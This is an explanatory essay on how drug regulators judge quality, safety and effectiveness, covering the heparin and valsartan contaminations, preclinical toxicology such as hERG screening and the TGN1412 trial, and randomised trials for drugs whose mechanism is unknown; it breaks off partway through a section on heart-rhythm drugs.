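Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows what can go wrong when regulators judge a product mainly by what it does. Manufacturers extract it from animal tissue, usually pig intestine. It is a mixture of sugar chains that differ in length and in the pattern of attached chemical groups. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues write in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (2019) that heparin's fine structure is still unknown and that nobody can fully sequence the chains.

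Because heparin was so hard to describe, quality control concentrated on its effect. Laboratories checked how well a sample slowed clotting and compared the result with that of a known standard. This was close to black-box testing, and it assumed that a contaminated sample would be weaker than a pure one.

In November 2007, dialysis patients in the United States began to have sudden allergic-type reactions. Someone had mixed their heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a common animal substance. The adulterant also slows clotting, so the mixture passed the test for that effect. According to Pew, a US public policy organisation, heparin cost nearly 100 times as much to produce as the adulterant. Nelson (2008) told a House committee that somebody had apparently added the adulterant to crude heparin in China, and that the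 required tests had not detected it. The Chinese government disputed that it had caused the reactions.

Devlin and colleagues report more than 100 deaths in North America alone, while *1D and 2D-HSQC NMR*, a study of heparin from different animals, reports at least 81 linked to the contaminated batches. Dialysis patients are often already seriously ill, so it is difficult to say how many of them the contaminant killed.

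To find the cause, Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues analysed the structure of batches associated with the reactions, using several independent methods (*Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate is a major contaminant in Heparin*, 2008). One of the main tools was nuclear magnetic resonance, in which chemists put a sample in a strong magnetic field and measure radio signals that depend on how its atoms are arranged. Another was capillary electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to separate molecules in a very narrow tube. On 19 March 2008, after weeks of work by government and university laboratories, the FDA (2008) told reporters what the contaminant was and that it looked like heparin in standard tests.

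The official US standard for heparin changed the same year. Manufacturers had to confirm that a sample was heparin before they measured its potency. They used magnetic resonance to look for 16 characteristic signals and electrophoresis to separate the contaminant. Later revisions required a more powerful magnet, replaced electrophoresis with a more reliable separation method and set limits on the lengths of heparin's chains. Laboratories also replaced the old clotting test with tests of heparin's effect on two specific clotting proteins.

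Regulators needed better tests, but most of the new ones examine what heparin is made of, and chemists could design a check for this contaminant only after they had worked out its structure. Devlin and colleagues warn that methods aimed at one known contaminant may miss the next one. Heparin also shows that regulators do not always insist on a complete description of a drug, since they had accepted it without one for decades and still do.

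### Valsartan and the impurity nobody looked for

In July 2018 regulators in Europe and the United States announced recalls of valsartan, a widely used blood-pressure drug. Some of the active ingredient contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. The contaminated ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer that had introduced a new synthesis route in 2012.

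The new route used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can break down and release dimethylamine. The company then added sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. In acid, nitrite forms nitrous acid, which reacts with dimethylamine to produce NDMA. Chemists had known about this kind of reaction for more than a century, and they had known since the 1950s that NDMA causes cancer in animals.

Routine purity tests did not look for NDMA and were not sensitive enough to find it by chance. Under the international guideline on impurities, a company normally reports an impurity in a drug like valsartan once it makes up 0.05% of the active ingredient, or 500 parts per million. The worst US tablets had about 20 micrograms of NDMA in 320 milligrams of valsartan, or roughly 63 parts per million. That concentration was about an eighth of the reporting threshold, but the amount of NDMA was about 200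 times the daily limit that regulators later set. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes.

A test revealed the problem in June 2018, when a customer checking the ingredient for leftover solvents noticed an unexplained signal and complained to the company. The new route had been in use for about six years by then. If the company's chemists had traced what each reagent could turn into, as EMA's Q11 guideline recommends, they could have predicted NDMA and looked for it from the start. In a warning letter that November, the FDA said the company had not adequately assessed whether the new process could form such impurities.

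Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner at the time, said that before the investigation neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. As with MCAS, the guidance called for an analysis that could have exposed the danger, but the people responsible did not take it far enough, and the regulators did not notice.

### Generics and the use of somebody else's trial

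The valsartan tablets recalled in the United States were generics, which are copies of a drug that another company developed. A generic's manufacturer has to show that its tablet contains the same active ingredient as the original, in the same strength and form, and delivers a similar amount of it into the blood at a similar rate. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the efficacy trials.

In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and the original on different occasions, and researchers measure the drug in their blood. They then calculate the ratio of the generic's average result to the original's. The 90% confidence interval for that ratio usually has to lie between 80% and 125%. A generic with a ratio of 95% and an interval from 88% to 103% would pass. With the same ratio but an interval from 78% to 116%, it would fail, because the study would leave too much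 doubt about the true difference.

A study of only a few dozen people can be enough for a generic drug that millions may take, because chemists have already shown that its tablets contain the same molecule as the original. If that molecule reaches the blood in the same way, the original company's trials apply to the copy too. This reasoning doesn't require knowing how the molecule works, so the FDA can approve generic lithium.

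Measuring drug levels in blood cannot replace chemical analysis of the drug, because a volunteer's valsartan level would look normal whether or not the tablet also contained NDMA. Companies therefore have to control the manufacture of a generic as carefully as that of a new drug, and older FDA guidance gave the same recommendations on manufacturing information for both.

### Biological products

An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, and a chemist can draw all of them. A typical antibody drug molecule has around 20,000. Living cells make the antibody and attach sugar chains that vary from one molecule to the next, so a single vial contains many slightly different versions. Small changes in temperature or in the cells' food can alter the mixture.

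According to EMA's Q11 guideline, such products can have so many properties that a company may be unable to fully evaluate each one's effect on safety and effectiveness. The company should instead rank the properties by risk and concentrate on the most important. Knowing how the drug works can help with the ranking. If an antibody works by attaching to a particular protein, a change at the point of attachment matters more than one elsewhere.

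Because the company can't describe the product completely, it has to control the process more tightly. It keeps a bank of frozen cells so that every batch starts from the same source, and it controls how the cells grow and how it purifies what they make. A test of the finished material might miss some dangers, such as a small amount of virus, so manufacturers have to deal with these earlier. They screen the cells for viruses and include steps that remove or destroy them.

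The line between ordinary drugs and biological products isn't always clear. *Nebulised heparin as a treatment for lung diseases* notes that the FDA regulates heparin as an ordinary drug, while the EMA applies its guidelines for biological products. Manufacturers in both the US and the EU now have to use sensitive methods to confirm heparin's identity and purity.

Even careful process control leaves some uncertainty. EMA's guideline states that an approved design space for a biological product may still allow unexpected changes, especially when the manufacturer changes the scale of production. The manufacturer may therefore have to compare the product made before and after the change in scale.

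Copies of biological products, called biosimilars, have traditionally needed more evidence than generics, often including a clinical trial comparing the copy with the original. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping that trial for many biosimilars, reasoning that modern laboratory methods can detect differences between two products more sensitively than a clinical trial can. As chemists learn to describe these products better, companies can do less testing in patients.

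### Manufacturing problems in the FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. The agency published more than 200 of these letters in a single database in July 2025 and released another 89 that September. It suspended publication in April 2026 after an anonymous company objected that confidential information could become public, and resumed in July.

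Two analyses used similar categories. PRV Watch's *CRL Dashboard* (2025) covers the July 2025 release, and *Behind the Rejections* (2025) examines the September letters. The second is by the FDA Group, a consultancy that is not part of the agency.

| Problem cited | Products later approved (284 letters) | Products not approved (89 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | 58% | 56% |
| Product quality | 43% | 47% |
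| Clinical evidence | 28% | 33% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a letter can cite several problems. Pharma Manufacturing combined the factory and quality categories and found at least one such problem in 150 of the 202 documents in the first release, or 74%.

A promising drug can fail on these grounds. Gilead's HIV drug lenacapavir was initially refused because its alkaline solution might damage the glass vials, and glass particles had already appeared in batches for clinical trials. The problem with Ascendis Pharma's hormone treatment Yorvipath was that the dose could vary between injection pens, or even between uses of the same pen. Drug Discovery News describes three gene and cell therapy programmes, including Ultragenyx's treatment for a rare childhood brain disease, that were held up by manufacturing concerns rather than doubts about safety or effectiveness.

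Every product in the first release of letters later won approval (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*), so the statistics probably overstate the share of rejections that involve manufacturing problems. Companies can often fix a factory, whereas a drug that doesn't work usually stays unapproved. RSM (2026), a consultancy that has reviewed more than 300 letters, found that quality was the most common problem among 219 products that were later approved, accounting for 90 rejections. When quality was the main problem, the median delay before approval was more than 21 months.

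In another analysis, RSM found that more than half of the factory problems in these letters arose because the FDA had been unable to complete an inspection, rather than because inspectors had found something wrong. The product-quality figures, 43% and 47%, are therefore better evidence that companies had failed to explain or control what they were making.

Clinical evidence plays a much larger role in older figures. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* examined drugs with new active ingredients that failed their first review between 2000 and 2012. According to IntuitionLabs' summary, manufacturing or labelling problems accounted for only 15% of 151 failures. Part of the difference is probably because the recent letters also cover biosimilars and new versions of existing drugs, which start with much of the clinical evidence already in place.

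*Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* examined decisions by the EMA's committee for human medicines from 2021 to 2025. Every refused application had clinical problems, and some also had quality problems, most often impurities. Manufacturing problems were more common among applications that companies withdrew before the committee gave its opinion, so a count of refusals alone would miss many of them.

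## Predicting a drug's harms before people take it

A drug may be poisonous even if the company can make every batch the same. The company has to predict the drug's harms before giving it to volunteers, because it can't responsibly discover them by waiting to see what happens. Part of the evidence comes from testing the drug on animals, which is close to black-box testing. The rest comes from knowing what the molecule is and what it is likely to do in a human body.

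### What a company must know before the first dose

For most drugs, companies follow an international guideline published in Europe as EMA's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009). The company gives the drug to two species of mammal, one of them not a rodent, usually for at least as long as the planned human trial. For trials longer than six months, this normally means six months in rodents and nine in the other species. The company raises the dose until the animals can't tolerate more or it reaches another accepted ceiling, such as 50 times the exposure expected in patients. Pathologists then examine the organs, and they can observe damage to a liver, for example, without knowing why it occurred.

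The company also compares how animals and humans break the drug down, often by mixing it with liver cells from each species. This chemical knowledge shows where the animal results don't apply to people. If one breakdown product makes up more than 10% of the drug-related material in people, and people have much more of it than the animals did, the company has to investigate it separately before the large late-stage trials, because the animal tests provide little information about it.

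Another set of studies covers a drug's effects on the heart and circulation, the nervous system and breathing. The ICH S7A guideline puts these systems first because their failure can kill within minutes. Engineers use the same kind of reasoning in a functional hazard assessment. In these studies, researchers mostly observe signs such as blood pressure, coordination and breathing rate.

Genetic tests combine the two approaches. The company checks whether the drug causes gene mutations before giving people a single dose, and also checks for chromosome damage before giving them repeated doses. Laboratory staff observe the damage directly. They look for it because mutations can lead to cancer, which might take decades to appear in patients.

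Toxicologists can then calculate a starting dose from the highest dose that did no harm in each species. In an invented example, that dose is 62 mg per kilogram in rats and 9 in dogs. Small animals usually need more of a drug per kilogram for the same effect, so under a 2005 FDA method the toxicologists divide the rat figure by 6.2 and the dog figure by 1.8 to get human equivalents of 10 and 5 mg per kilogram. They then divide the lower one by a safety factor of ten, which gives 0.5 mg per kilogram, or 30 mg for a 60 kg volunteer. This calculation doesn't depend on how the drug works, although in its guideline the EMA tells companies to consider that too.

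Biological products have their own guideline, ICH S6, because the standard testing programme often doesn't suit them. An antibody drug works by attaching to a particular target, so testing it in a species where it doesn't attach, or attaches without any effect, can reveal little. According to FDA's draft guidance *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), most antibodies are active only in humans and other primates. The body also breaks them down like any other protein, so unusual breakdown products are rarely a concern. Toxicologists therefore need to know what the product is before they can choose useful tests.

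### hERG and the heart-rhythm screen

Terfenadine was a popular hay fever drug that occasionally caused torsade de pointes, a fast, irregular heart rhythm that can kill. The liver normally converts nearly all of it into a safer compound before it reaches the heart. Some antibiotics and antifungal drugs block the enzyme that does this, so patients who took them with terfenadine could have dangerous amounts of it in their blood. The manufacturer withdrew it from the US market in 1998.

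Torsade is usually far too rare to appear in a trial before approval, so companies look for an earlier step in the process that causes it. At each heartbeat, sodium and calcium flow into the heart's muscle cells, and potassium then flows out, which resets them for the next beat. Some of the potassium leaves through a channel called hERG. FDA slides describe what can happen when a drug blocks this channel. The cells take longer to reset, which appears on a heart trace as a longer QT interval. Meanwhile, sodium and calcium keep flowing in without enough potassium flowing out to balance them. This can trigger extra beats, which can start torsade.

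Under the ICH S7B guideline, laboratories grow cells that carry the human hERG channel and measure the current through it as they add more of the drug. Toxicologists have often treated it as reassuring if the drug halves the current only at a concentration about 30 times higher than any expected in patients' blood. The company also measures the QT interval in animals. A companion guideline, E14, covers trials in people that can detect a change in the interval of about five thousandths of a second.

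This screen produces false alarms. The inside of the hERG channel is unusually roomy, so molecules of many shapes can block it. Some of these molecules don't cause torsade, because a drug may also reduce the flow of sodium or calcium into the cell, which offsets the loss of potassium current.

| Drug | Main channels blocked | QT interval | Torsade risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dofetilide | hERG | Longer | High |
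| Ranolazine | hERG and late sodium | Slightly longer | Low |
| Verapamil | hERG and calcium | Little change | Low |

A company that dropped every hERG-blocking drug would have lost verapamil, a widely used heart drug. A 2016 progress report listed in HESI's *Peer Reviewed Publications* concluded in its abstract that the two guidelines had kept potentially dangerous drugs off the market but had "unduly constrained" development.

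The progress report came from CiPA, a project to improve the screen. Its researchers measure a drug's effect on several channels and enter the results into a computer model of a human heart cell, which calculates whether the currents still balance. They built the method with 12 drugs of known risk and tested it on 16 others, where it separated the riskier drugs from the safer ones fairly well. The sample is small, but the result is more convincing than it would be for a method that relied on statistics alone, because physiologists already had good evidence for how the channels interact.

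Regulators have since added questions and answers on integrated risk assessment, published in EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B*. A company now considers the hERG result, the animal study and the human heart traces together. Reassuring results from the first two can reduce the human evidence it needs, while a worrying result can lead to further work with models like CiPA's. CiPA's model covers only the causes its designers included. According to the FDA slides, a drug can also lengthen the QT interval without acting on the ion channels in the model, for example through the nerves that control the heart.

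### ICH M7 and the 1.5 microgram limit

Some impurities left over from making a drug can damage DNA. ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7, allows a company to rule out many suspected impurities based on their structure, without testing them.

To check whether an impurity is likely to cause mutations, the company has to use two kinds of computer model. The first applies rules, written by experts, about chemical features that tend to cause mutations. One rule covers aromatic amines, because liver enzymes can turn them into a form that bonds to DNA. The second is a statistical model trained on thousands of earlier test results to find which features are associated with mutations. It can pick up patterns that no chemist has written down, although some of those may be coincidences. If neither model predicts that the impurity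 causes mutations, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic.

Under M7, both models should follow the OECD's validation principles. These require a clear description of the method, measured accuracy and a stated range of molecules to which it applies. They require a mechanistic explanation only "if possible", so a company can use a prediction that nobody can fully explain. But an expert can review the result, which seems to make it more reliable. In a 2012 survey of eight companies, Krista Dobo and colleagues found that when the software cleared a compound, it was right 94% of the time, or 99% with expert review.

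If a model predicts that an impurity may cause mutations, the company can run an Ames test. Laboratory staff take bacteria with a mutation that stops them making histidine, a nutrient they need, and put them on a plate containing very little of it. Only bacteria in which a new mutation has restored the ability can form colonies. If plates with the impurity grow many more colonies than plates without it, the impurity is causing mutations. Staff repeat the test with an extract of rat liver, because some chemicals become harmful only after the liver has altered them. A negative Ames result normally overrides the model's prediction.

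If the company skips the test or the impurity fails it, the usual limit for lifelong treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day. As Outsourcing-Pharma's *ICH Draft Guidance Aims to Help Stamp Out Drug Impurities* (2013) explains, regulators want a marketed drug's impurities to cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people.

Toxicologists can derive a limit for a well-studied carcinogen from the daily dose that gives tumours to half the animals over a lifetime. They assume that risk is proportional to dose, so they divide that dose by 50,000 to reduce the risk from one in two to one in 100,000. For ethylene oxide, the dose in rats is 21.3 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 50,000 and multiplying by a human body weight of 50 kg gives a limit of 21.3 micrograms a day.

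Most impurities have no such animal data, so toxicologists derived a general limit for them by applying the same straight-line method to hundreds of known carcinogens. At 0.15 micrograms a day, most of these carcinogens would cause no more than one extra cancer per million people. Because patients benefit from a medicine, regulators accept ten times that risk, which gives a limit of 1.5 micrograms a day. For treatment lasting up to a month, the limit is 120 micrograms a day.

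Nobody could check these figures by observing patients, since roughly four in ten people develop cancer anyway. The straight line is a deliberately cautious assumption, but the general limit still isn't strict enough for a few very potent chemical families, including the nitrosamines that contaminated valsartan. Regulators allow only 0.096 micrograms a day of one nitrosamine, NDMA, so a chemist has to recognise the family before choosing a limit.

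### TGN1412 and the first six volunteers

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. All six became ill within about 90 minutes and later suffered multiple organ failure. They all survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes. Investigators looked for contamination or a dosing mistake and found neither.

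TeGenero had followed the usual method for choosing the dose, and had started below the limit it gave. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram. Dividing by 3.1, the conversion factor for monkeys, gives a human equivalent of 16 mg per kilogram, and the safety factor of ten reduces that to 1.6. The company started at 0.1 mg per kilogram, a sixteenth of that limit and 1/500 of the monkey dose.

A different calculation, from how strongly the antibody binds, would have looked much less comfortable. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. In a 70 kg man the dose was 7 mg, and in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma that gives a concentration of roughly 19 nanomolar, the unit chemists use to count molecules in a liquid. The antibody occupies half of the receptors at about 1.9 nanomolar. When there is plenty of antibody, the share of receptors occupied is

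C / (C + K) = 19 / (19 + 1.9) ≈ 91%

where C is the concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. The first dose ever given to a person therefore took up about nine-tenths of the available receptors. This was especially risky because TGN1412 didn't block CD28. It switched T cells on, and could do so without the second signal they normally need.

TGN1412 binds to a part of CD28 that is identical in monkeys and humans, which is why the monkeys had seemed a good choice. In 2010, scientists at the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported that certain memory T cells, which can release large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, have CD28 on their surface in humans but lose it in these monkeys. The antibody could therefore bind in both species but set off the dangerous reaction only in humans.

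Tests on human cells had not given a warning about the antibody TGN1412 either. Scientists later reproduced the reaction in the laboratory, but the result depended on details such as whether the antibody was fixed to a surface or loose in the liquid. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) uses the case to argue that tests on human blood and immune cells can be more accurate than animal studies. But according to the title of a study it cites in support, the whole-blood versions are "poorly predictive" of what TGN1412 did.

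In 2007, European regulators issued guidance for high-risk drugs that bases the starting dose on the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect. If TeGenero had aimed to fill 10% of the receptors, the same formula would have given a dose about 90 times smaller, roughly 0.001 mg per kilogram. Another company later resumed testing the antibody, starting at 0.0001 mg per kilogram, a thousandth of the London dose. Volunteers tolerated that dose, and gradual increases did not cause the same reaction.

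The receptor calculation supports the idea that a better understanding of the mechanism would have protected the volunteers. But partial understanding also helped mislead the company, which trusted the monkey results because the receptor was identical. That argument made people more confident and was incomplete in a way nobody had noticed, whereas the binding calculation could only have made them more cautious. One simple precaution required no biology. The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, and if they had waited a few hours after the first, probably only one would have been hurt.

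A 2016 trial in Rennes, France, showed that knowing a drug's target isn't enough to predict its harms either. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked an enzyme that other companies' drugs had blocked without serious harm. One volunteer died after repeated doses. Researchers later found that the drug also acted on several other enzymes, but could not prove that this caused the death.

### How often animals give the right warning

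The best-known figures come from *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, published by Harry Olson and colleagues in 2000. Twelve drug companies supplied data on 150 compounds that had caused 221 kinds of harm in people. Animal studies had shown a matching harm in 71% of cases. Studies in non-rodents alone matched 63% and studies in rodents alone matched 43%, which supports testing in two species. Nearly all the matches had appeared in studies lasting a month or less.

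Every compound in that study had harmed people, so it could measure missed warnings but not false ones. A test that flagged every drug as harmful would have scored 100%. In 2017, Thomas Monticello and colleagues addressed this by collecting 182 compounds from an industry consortium, including some that had caused no harm in early human trials. Animal tests showed a problem in 48% of the cases where people were harmed, and correctly showed none in 84% of the cases where people weren't.

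Those two figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common harm was. The study also found that a warning in animals correctly predicted harm in people 43% of the time, and a clean result correctly predicted safety 86% of the time. Together, the four figures imply that people were harmed in about a fifth of the cases. Always predicting safety would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, and a clean animal result raised that only to 86%. A warning was more informative, raising the chance of harm from about 20% to 43%.

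The studies probably understate the value of animal tests, because companies often abandon the most poisonous compounds before anyone takes them. The FDA's 2026 report attributes the high failure rate of drugs in human trials to the limits of animal testing, but many of those drugs failed because they didn't work, which toxicity studies aren't meant to predict.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of harm. In 2018 Matthew Clark and Thomas Steger-Hartmann compared animal and human reports for more than 3,000 approved drugs and found that agreement depended heavily on the species and the effect. Tests on dogs can reveal a disturbed heart rhythm, for example, but not symptoms that a patient would have to describe, such as a headache.

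### The FDA's plan to replace animal studies

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it wanted to move away from animal studies, aiming within three to five years to make them the exception in safety testing before human trials, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Recent Release of a Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing* (2025). The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* starts with antibodies, then extends to other biological products and eventually to new chemical drugs. The replacements include computer models, tests on human cells, and organs-on-chips, small devices in which living human cells imitate part of an organ.

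The FDA issued the antibody guidance as a draft in December 2025. Studies in monkeys and other non-rodents would generally stop at three months if the company added a risk assessment. That assessment can cover how the antibody works, where its target occurs in the body and what happened with similar antibodies. The FDA proposes no animal toxicity studies if the antibody doesn't bind its target in any test species or binds without any effect, or if animal results for other antibodies against that target have failed to predict harm in people.

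A second draft, in March 2026, described how to validate an alternative method. Under this draft, developers should define what the method is for, show that it is relevant to human biology, document how it performs and explain why it suits the decision. RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* notes that a test on human cells might help explain a harm that animals can't reproduce because of species differences.

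In its report that April, the FDA rated its progress on every goal as "achieved" or "exceeded". Some items had little to do with replacing animals, such as the first AI tool the agency qualified, AIM-NASH, which is for use in clinical trials for a liver disease. A liver-on-a-chip was still in the final stages of qualification. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* describes a paper by outside experts who saw an early impact but expected difficulty in expanding the programme and getting other countries to agree.

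The agency's regulations are also still changing. On 21 September the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing terms such as "animal studies" with "nonclinical studies", without banning animal studies or changing the standard of evidence. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the rule can't take effect before February 2027, according to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026). The campaign group adds that the House and Senate have passed different versions of a bill that would require the change. It also objects that new methods must be validated when animal tests never had to be.

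That objection is fair, and the accuracy figures partly support it. But a whole animal can fall ill for a reason nobody thought of, whereas a test on one channel or one kind of cell can reveal only the harms its designers chose to look for. Replacing animals therefore increases the need to understand the drug and the body, because companies rely on that understanding to choose which tests to run.

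### Rofecoxib and the harms that appear after approval

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach. Rofecoxib was designed on the sensible theory that blocking only COX-2 would relieve pain and cause fewer ulcers.

In a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, published in 2000, rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, but the people taking it had more heart attacks, 20 against 4 in the final count. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, since it can make blood less likely to clot. Another possibility was that rofecoxib had raised the risk. Garret FitzGerald and colleagues had reported in 1999 that blocking COX-2, as rofecoxib does, reduced signs of prostacyclin, a substance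 that widens blood vessels and discourages clots, while leaving a clot-promoting substance largely unaffected. Both explanations were plausible, and researchers couldn't distinguish between them using a trial without a placebo group.

In a later trial, Merck gave about 2,600 people either rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. There were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib, and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on the market. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, although that estimate depends on applying trial results to a much larger and more varied population.

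The difference between the two groups is about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year, so the harm wasn't especially rare. It was hard to notice because heart attacks are already common in older people. Reports from doctors and patients, which regulators collect for every approved drug, are much better at revealing unusual harms, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult.

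Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA more power to require safety studies and label changes after approval. The FDA also built Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and medical records and can compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't. The comparison doesn't require a theory of how the drug causes harm, but someone still has to choose which harm to look for and which patients to compare.

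FitzGerald's explanation is now widely accepted, and it suggested that other drugs of the same kind could be dangerous too. One of them, celecoxib, stayed on the market while a trial compared it with naproxen and ibuprofen in about 24,000 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease. In the results, published in 2016, 2.3% of those on celecoxib had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The doses of celecoxib were moderate, and more than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug early, so the trial doesn't settle whether higher doses are safe.

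## Showing that a drug works when its mechanism may be unknown

Regulators tolerate some harm from a drug if it does enough good, so a company also has to prove that its drug works. A company can win approval by showing that patients did better with the drug than without it, even if nobody knows why, so the popular picture of drug approval is largely right on this point.

### What US law asks for

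Until 1962, US law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress then added a requirement for "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, sets out the legal definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and qualified experts must be able to fairly conclude from it that the drug will do what its label claims, but the definition doesn't mention a mechanism.

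An investigation of this kind has to separate the drug's effect from other reasons a patient might seem to improve, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect or a doctor's optimism. FDA rules therefore ask for a comparison group, a fair way to decide who gets the drug, precautions against bias, a reliable measure of the result and a sound analysis. The improvement also has to be large enough to matter to patients.

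A drug trial commonly counts as successful only if a useless drug would do as well by luck no more than once in 40 trials. The FDA traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

The FDA's labelling rules allow for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. A prescription drug's label must summarise how the drug is known to act in people. If nobody knows, the company must state that on the label.

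### What scientists know about lithium and paracetamol

Lithium's use in psychiatry began with a mistaken theory. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, and he injected guinea pigs with compounds found in urine. He used a lithium salt because it dissolved well. The animals became lethargic, so he tried lithium on ten patients with mania, and they improved.

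Better evidence came from a Danish trial published in 1970. Poul Christian Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues took 84 women who had been on lithium for at least a year and secretly switched some of them to a placebo. Of the 39 on placebo, 21 relapsed, while none of the 45 who stayed on lithium did. If lithium had no effect and the women were assigned at random, the probability of all 21 relapses falling in the placebo group would be about one in 500 million.

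That calculation requires no theory of how lithium works. People can still dispute what the trial showed, because stopping lithium suddenly can itself provoke a relapse. Researchers answered that objection with further trials, including some in which patients started lithium instead of stopping it.

Lithium inhibits several enzymes in brain cells, including GSK-3 and inositol monophosphatase. Scientists still don't know which of these effects steadies a patient's mood, or whether any of them does. But doctors know that the kidneys remove lithium from the body and that the useful dose is close to a poisonous one, so they measure the level in a patient's blood.

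Paracetamol (acetaminophen) has a similar history. Doctors first gave it to patients in the 1890s. One explanation for how it works is that it weakly blocks the same COX enzymes as naproxen, but mainly in the brain. Another involves AM404, a substance the body makes from paracetamol. In 2025, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported that AM404 also blocks sodium channels in pain-sensing nerves outside the brain. The same year, a group at Indiana University pointed to an enzyme other than COX. Several of these explanations could be partly right.

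Scientists understand much better how an overdose of paracetamol destroys the liver. The body turns some of the drug into a toxic by-product and normally neutralises it with glutathione, which an overdose uses up. Doctors treat the overdose with acetylcysteine, which helps the liver make more glutathione.

An often-cited estimate is that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target, meaning the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues quoted both numbers in *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (2012), but showed that the first was too high. They used software to compare the structures of drugs listed as having no known target with those of molecules whose targets were known. For most of the drugs, the software predicted a target that earlier papers had already reported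 but that was missing from the databases. Only 13 drugs approved by the FDA still had no known target. Among drugs sold worldwide, the number fell from 352 to 44, or from 25% to 4%.

A 2017 inventory by Rita Santos and colleagues lists 893 human and microbial targets through which 1,578 FDA-approved drugs act. It covers only targets that scientists have identified, so it doesn't show how many drugs still have no known target.

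Knowing a drug's target is also only part of knowing its mechanism. Fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, blocks a protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. It does this within hours, but patients usually take weeks to feel better, and nobody has fully explained the delay. A database would still list fluoxetine as a drug with a known target. Drugs whose target is uncertain, like lithium, are a minority, but a larger group of drugs help patients for reasons that are not fully understood.

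### Why random assignment can replace an explanation

Suppose doctors give a new heart drug mainly to their sickest patients. Those patients die at a higher rate than others, so the drug looks harmful even if it helps. An analyst can correct for differences between the groups, but only for those that someone recorded.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to receive the drug or not. The two groups then tend to be alike in age, severity of illness, diet, genes and everything else that affects survival, including causes nobody has discovered. Any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be.

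Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients die on placebo and 240 of 1,000 die on the drug. A useless drug would do at least that well in about one in 800 trials. The best estimate is that the drug prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10. A statistician could calculate all this without knowing whether the drug acts on the heart, the kidneys or the blood.

Randomisation works only if the researchers keep the comparison fair throughout the trial. If many patients drop out, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. If a side effect reveals who is taking the drug, patients may try harder on a walking test. Under the FDA draft, either problem can disqualify a trial whose design looked sound.

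The result is also an average for the people who took part. In the imaginary trial, the death counts would be the same whether the drug saved 60 people and harmed nobody or saved 160 and killed 100 others. A doctor who could tell in advance which patients the drug would harm could save more lives, but would need to know something about how the drug works or have trial data on the right subgroups.

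Randomisation also does not show what will happen to people unlike those in the trial. If nobody over 75 took part, a doctor treating a frail 85-year-old needs some reason to think that age makes no important difference. The FDA wants companies to enrol people who resemble the future patients, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. For patients who still differ from those in the trial, doctors rely on biological knowledge, such as how ageing kidneys handle the drug.

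### Heart-rhythm drugs and cancer drugs with the wrong explanation

Trials have also protected patients from drugs backed by convincing but wrong explanations. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to prevent deaths.

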